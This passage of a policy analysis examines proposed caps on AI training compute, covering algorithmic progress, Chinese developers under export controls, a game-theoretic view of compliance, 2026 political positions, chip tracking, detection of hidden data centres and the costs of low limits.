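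On those figures, a frozen cap would lower g from 3 to 2.5, and a hundredfold fall would take 5.0 years instead of 4.2. The difference is modest because compute grows only threefold between the two measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues studied a decade in which it grew enormously. Davidson is guessing at how AI companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data. His argument also concerns compute that stays level, while MIRI's cap would force the largest runs well below their present size. Scale-dependent methods would then lose some of the value they already have, so the cap's effect should be larger.

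*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, models how AI progress would respond if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Both this length and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows AI progress in proportion. Under one projection of OpenAI's future compute, AI would master month-long tasks seven years later than if the earlier trend continued.

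This is about as favourable to caps as the evidence gets, but much of this result comes from the model's assumptions. Compute, researchers and money all grew together in those years, so the data cannot show which of them mattered most. The model also assumes that AI cannot improve its own software in a runaway process without more hardware, which is the case people who want caps fear most.

In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Halving research compute therefore slows progress by about 27 percent (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). If that applies to efficiency gains, a hundredfold gain would take about 5.7 years instead of 4.2. In Larsen and Dean's example, their 15 percent cap would slow progress by almost half at first.

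By the same equation, developers could cancel out a halving of research compute with about 76 percent more labour, and AI systems can supply labour much faster than companies can hire people. In practice, extra labour may not help that much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineers at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a limit on research compute would work better than Tadepalli's equation suggests.

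These findings favour limits on research compute over limits on training runs. A company barred from training larger models can use its spare chips for experiments, which could raise g. Aguirre's cap would allow this. A strict limit on chips would restrict both training and experiments.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which is a rough natural test of how much compute matters. If compute were decisive, Chinese developers should have fallen far behind.

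They became very efficient instead. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta had used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier. The two models' performance was broadly similar. But Llama's training was unusually wasteful, as Shah's objection to Scher shows, and DeepSeek's figure covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek-V3 also activates only a small part of its network for each piece of text, a method that other companies had already developed.

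Two years later, the gap was still small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The true gap to the frontier is larger, because leading companies hold back stronger models. By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest publicly available model in December.

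Export controls are also a poor proxy for a cap. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, rent computing power abroad or obtain smuggled hardware. They could also read published research and train on the output of American models, which grew more capable every few months. Nobody knows how much further along they would be without the controls, or how much of their efficiency came from the shortage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a cap that limits every developer equally. It is much better evidence that under a partial cap, developers with fewer chips can stay close behind as long as somebody else is allowed to go ahead.

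## Whether a cap would be accepted and enforced

A cap that binds only some developers leaves their rivals free to exceed it, so rivals have to agree to the cap and then keep to it. Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed on a cap and each must decide whether to obey it. The table uses invented numbers to show the results, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B obeys the cap | B breaks it |
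|---|---|---|
| A obeys the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both obey a cap and 1 point if both break it and race. Both prefer the cap, but each gains a point by breaking it, whatever the other does. If neither can see what the other is doing, both will probably race.

Verification can deter cheating even if inspectors miss some of it. Suppose they catch a cheating developer with probability p before it gains anything, and the other developer then starts racing too, so that both score 1. Cheating then earns 4(1 − p) + p points on average, or 4 − 3p, which is less than the 3 points for obeying if p is above one third. If winning in secret earned 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than about 78 percent of cheating developers.

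The example assumes that both developers prefer a mutual cap to a race. A developer who expects to win, or who thinks the danger is exaggerated, may prefer to race, and even thorough inspection would not give that developer a reason to sign an agreement.

AI companies describe their situation in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of several of them wrote in July that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's.

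A company that held back would quickly fall behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. If two companies started with equal purchases and only one grew with the market, the other would be buying one-fourth as much computing power after eighteen months.

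A developer that depends on the leader is less tempted to break away. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A rule for American companies alone would therefore slow China somewhat too, though Chinese companies could continue their own research.

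### Support and opposition in 2026

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is evidence of pressure towards restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among its signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they asked only for such tools to be prepared and did not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

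Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. One company can evidently slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, though it gives up little by waiting two weeks. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his plan restricts what companies do with new models, not how much compute they use. The plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

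Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers again apply to models and their capabilities.

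A bill that Anthropic drafted uses compute as a threshold, treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His objection has some merit, because a well-funded start-up can afford enough compute to reach the threshold. A thousand H100s, which cost roughly $30 million to $40 million, could perform 10²⁵ operations in under four months at full speed. But Anthropic trained some of its frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups might also exempt the models the law is meant to cover.

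Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither leader announced a limit on compute.

Local voters have restricted compute more directly, though mostly for other reasons. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that loses such a vote can build somewhere else, so these measures affect where chips are installed more than how many there are.

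The proposal closest to a compute cap comes from Lifland and colleagues. In one version, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work they publish. That leaves 5 percent for everything else, a third of what Larsen and Dean's cap would allow for capabilities research.

Much of the resistance to a cap comes from concerns about money and China. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and reports that policymakers fear giving Chinese developers the lead.

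An agreement with China would answer that fear if both countries could accept the terms. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a deal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Even AI Futures Project puts the risk that the deal would fail within a decade, wholly or in large part, at about 48 percent.

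This objection is stronger than a general complaint about mistrust, because inspections can reveal cheating but cannot make an unequal deal attractive. It counts most against a sweeping agreement made all at once. The same critic favours starting with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

### Counting the chips

To enforce a cap, governments would have to count the chips, find hidden sites, check what known sites are doing and respond to violations. Chips already sold are harder to count than new ones, which come from only a few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

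Smugglers have probably moved some of these chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that smuggled chips may have no formal sales records, so investigators who follow purchases can miss them. Governments may also stockpile chips before a ban or keep them in military sites closed to foreign inspectors.

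The count also has to extend well beyond the famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is easy to identify, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use a good part of it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements. But a rule that applied only to the five leading developers would not cover those chips, and someone else could rent them to train a model.

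That gap may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the total. If they had 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Inspectors would then have fewer companies to watch, though each would be far more powerful.

### Finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a limit is lowered, the search for hidden sites is the first technical step to fail. Cooling equipment and electricity use reveal large sites. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed every smaller one. The table gives their description of each size of site and the time its chips would need, at full speed, to reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre's of 10²⁷.

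| Size of site | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Real training runs are slower than this, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain. Inspectors who could find only the biggest sites might still enforce Aguirre's cap, whereas a shipping container of chips could exceed MIRI's within a year. Unfortunately, Aguirre's cap, though easier to enforce, is the one that would have allowed the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

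These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their detection limit rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies with informants and better instruments may be able to detect much smaller sites.

Cheats could also spread a training run over many small sites or ordinary computers, but this is still difficult. The largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

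### Checking known sites and responding to violations

Once inspectors know where the chips are, lowering the limit does not make the chips much harder to monitor. Inspectors can visit, measure power use and repeat part of a declared job to verify the result. If all else fails, they can cut the building's power and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider enforcement at known sites technically solvable, though they leave legal and commercial obstacles aside.

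Turning chips off also stops them from serving customers, so governments would prefer tools that can tell permitted work from forbidden training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. These include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Programs that recognise training from power and network use have reached 95 percent accuracy when users cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested them against users trying to fool them.

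Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, the compute needed for a given model would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest total in that estimate. A cap that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors and power switches. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

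Once a violation is detected, someone has to respond to it. In the two-developer example, catching a cheat helped only because the other developer responded, by starting the race that both wanted to avoid. A penalty that falls on the cheat alone would deter more. Barnett thinks an agreement needs credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, and admits that leaders might be unwilling to go that far. But he expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would also enforce the agreement against others. That seems plausible if the violator is a small country with a secret data centre, but much less plausible if it has nuclear weapons.

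### How governments could lose the chance

Barnett, who works at MIRI, also asks which developments would stop governments from restraining AI in the future, and sorts them by how easily they could be undone. A government that refuses inspections now can accept them later, and a weak deterrent can be strengthened. Chips would be hard to collect once they were widespread, and discoveries that make training more efficient are almost impossible to take back.

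The largest openly published models fit in about a terabyte, which an ordinary external drive can hold. No known method lets a developer prove that every copy of a finished model has been deleted.

Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett infers from this that governments should start early with cheap preparations, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Even someone who doubts the rest of MIRI's programme has good reason to support these measures, because governments can take them without committing to a cap.

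### The costs of a low limit

A limit on compute does little against harms that need hardly any compute. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would provide more compute than the highest estimate for any of the campaigns, and would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. Puri also measured the compute needed for ordinary work, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and detecting spam. Each job needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

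One reply is that a cap still prevents attackers from operating on a larger scale. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, but notes that the automated campaign around the Brexit referendum involved only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. A better reply is that the proposals for hard caps target superintelligence, and their advocates never offered them as a way to stop fraud. Puri's results are a good argument against relying on compute limits for every kind of AI risk, but they provide little evidence about whether a cap could delay the most powerful systems.

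Critics of Plan A have also warned of an "Orwellian dystopia", because businesses and researchers use AI chips for many harmless purposes, and whoever controls the chips would have power over those uses too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan would mainly require factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, much as the United States already requires of companies that make and sell addictive medicines. The Trump administration imposed comparable rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip makers' customers. The essay adds that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, by leaving one company or government far ahead.

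The comparison with medicines works for paperwork and inspections, but less well for another part of Plan A, under which either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in any data centre. No medicines regulator has comparable power over other countries' economies. The essay's author also concedes that the plan would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop those meant to spread it. This danger grows as the limit falls towards the level of home computers.

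The remaining problem is overhang, the computing power that builds up while a cap is in place. If a cap held for three years while chip sales kept doubling every nine months, manufacturers would be selling sixteen times as much computing power each quarter by the end. If someone then broke the cap, or a government suddenly lifted it, the jump in compute could be much bigger than would have been possible at the start.

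Advocates have two main answers. One is to also limit chip production, as Scher and colleagues propose. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit. Limiting production would stop hardware from piling up but would do nothing about unused algorithms, which is another reason MIRI wants to restrict research. The other, which Plan A adopts, is to raise the cap gradually, so that developers use some of the new capacity as it appears. That makes a sudden jump smaller but also shortens the delay.
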